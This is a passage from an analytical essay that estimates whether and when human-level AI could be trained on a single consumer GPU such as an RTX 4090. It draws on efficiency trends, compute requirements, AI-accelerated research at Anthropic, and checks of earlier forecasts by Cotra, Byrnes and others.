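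Davidson nevertheless thinks this barely distorts AI companies' own measurements, because a company typically compares its new model with one trained on perhaps a third of the computation. This is a good argument about AI companies, but it doesn't support the forecast for a home computer. That forecast requires the gains to hold after a 38,000-fold reduction in computation, so six years is an optimistic estimate.

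### Can the gains continue?

For now, progress is speeding up. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. After reading an investigation by the evaluation group METR, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, the yearly gain would rise from 6-fold to 36-fold, and the gap would close in about three years.

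Much of this acceleration depends on large computers. METR attributed 80 per cent of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic used for experiments. In one model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

A team with the same labour and a hundredth of the computing power would progress at about an eighth of the speed. Even if a human-level system could eventually be trained on one card, discovering how to do so might require a data centre. People at home would also have to wait for the company to publish its methods or for someone else to rediscover them.

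There is no accepted estimate of the minimum computation needed to train such a system. One comparison is a human childhood, which Byrnes estimates at 6 × 10²² FLOP. Reducing training from 10²⁶ FLOP to that level would take a 1,600-fold improvement in efficiency, or about four years at sixfold a year. If his estimate is right, brains are evidence that learning with this much computation is possible, although evolution prepared them for it. Fitting the training into one year on an RTX 4090 would require a method 24 times more efficient than the brain, or 240 times if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and no known learner is that efficient.

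Memorising facts may set a tighter limit for today's networks. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such networks could store 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times. If each token of text contains 8 bits of new facts, learning 125 MB, the low estimate of what an adult remembers, would take a billion parameters and 12.5 billion tokens, counting the repetitions. That is 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or ten days on an RTX 4090. Learning 10 GB would take 80 times as many of both, and so about 180 years on the same card. In one year the card could learn roughly 0.7 GB. A system that looked most facts up on a disk would avoid much of this computation.

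### Forecasts that can already be judged

Christiano was right about chess, as the slowed-down engines show.

Cotra's anchors are harder to judge because they count the computation that 2020's algorithms would need. If the computation needed for training has fallen by a factor of three to six each year since mid-2020, then 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to between 10²⁹ and 10³¹ FLOP in 2020. That is well above the lifetime anchor's central figure of 10²⁷, yet nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has happened. The lifetime figure therefore looks too low for her target, though she gave it a wide margin of error. The figure of 10³³ is still 90 to 8,000 times larger than the 2020 equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP today. Cotra now writes that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. If that happened, 10³³ would probably be too high.

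The Metaculus median already looks high compared with what leading models use. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter and 60 tokens a second, that is 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than one five-thousandth of the median. These models do not yet match people at everything, but a successor could use a thousand times as much computation and still be below the median.

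The same guess gives some support to both Byrnes and Cannell. An RTX 4090 does enough arithmetic to run such a model at that speed, but it has far too little memory. Nesov assumes that the model has eight times as many parameters as it uses for each token, or 3.6 trillion. At 4 bits each, these would take up 1.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 75 such cards.

Byrnes's probabilities are conditional on someone learning how to build a system of von Neumann's ability, so they cannot be tested yet. Hardware improvements have so far done little to make his 85 per cent forecast for 2033 more likely to come true. Four years after the RTX 4090 went on sale, the best gaming card is only about a quarter faster at standard floating-point arithmetic.
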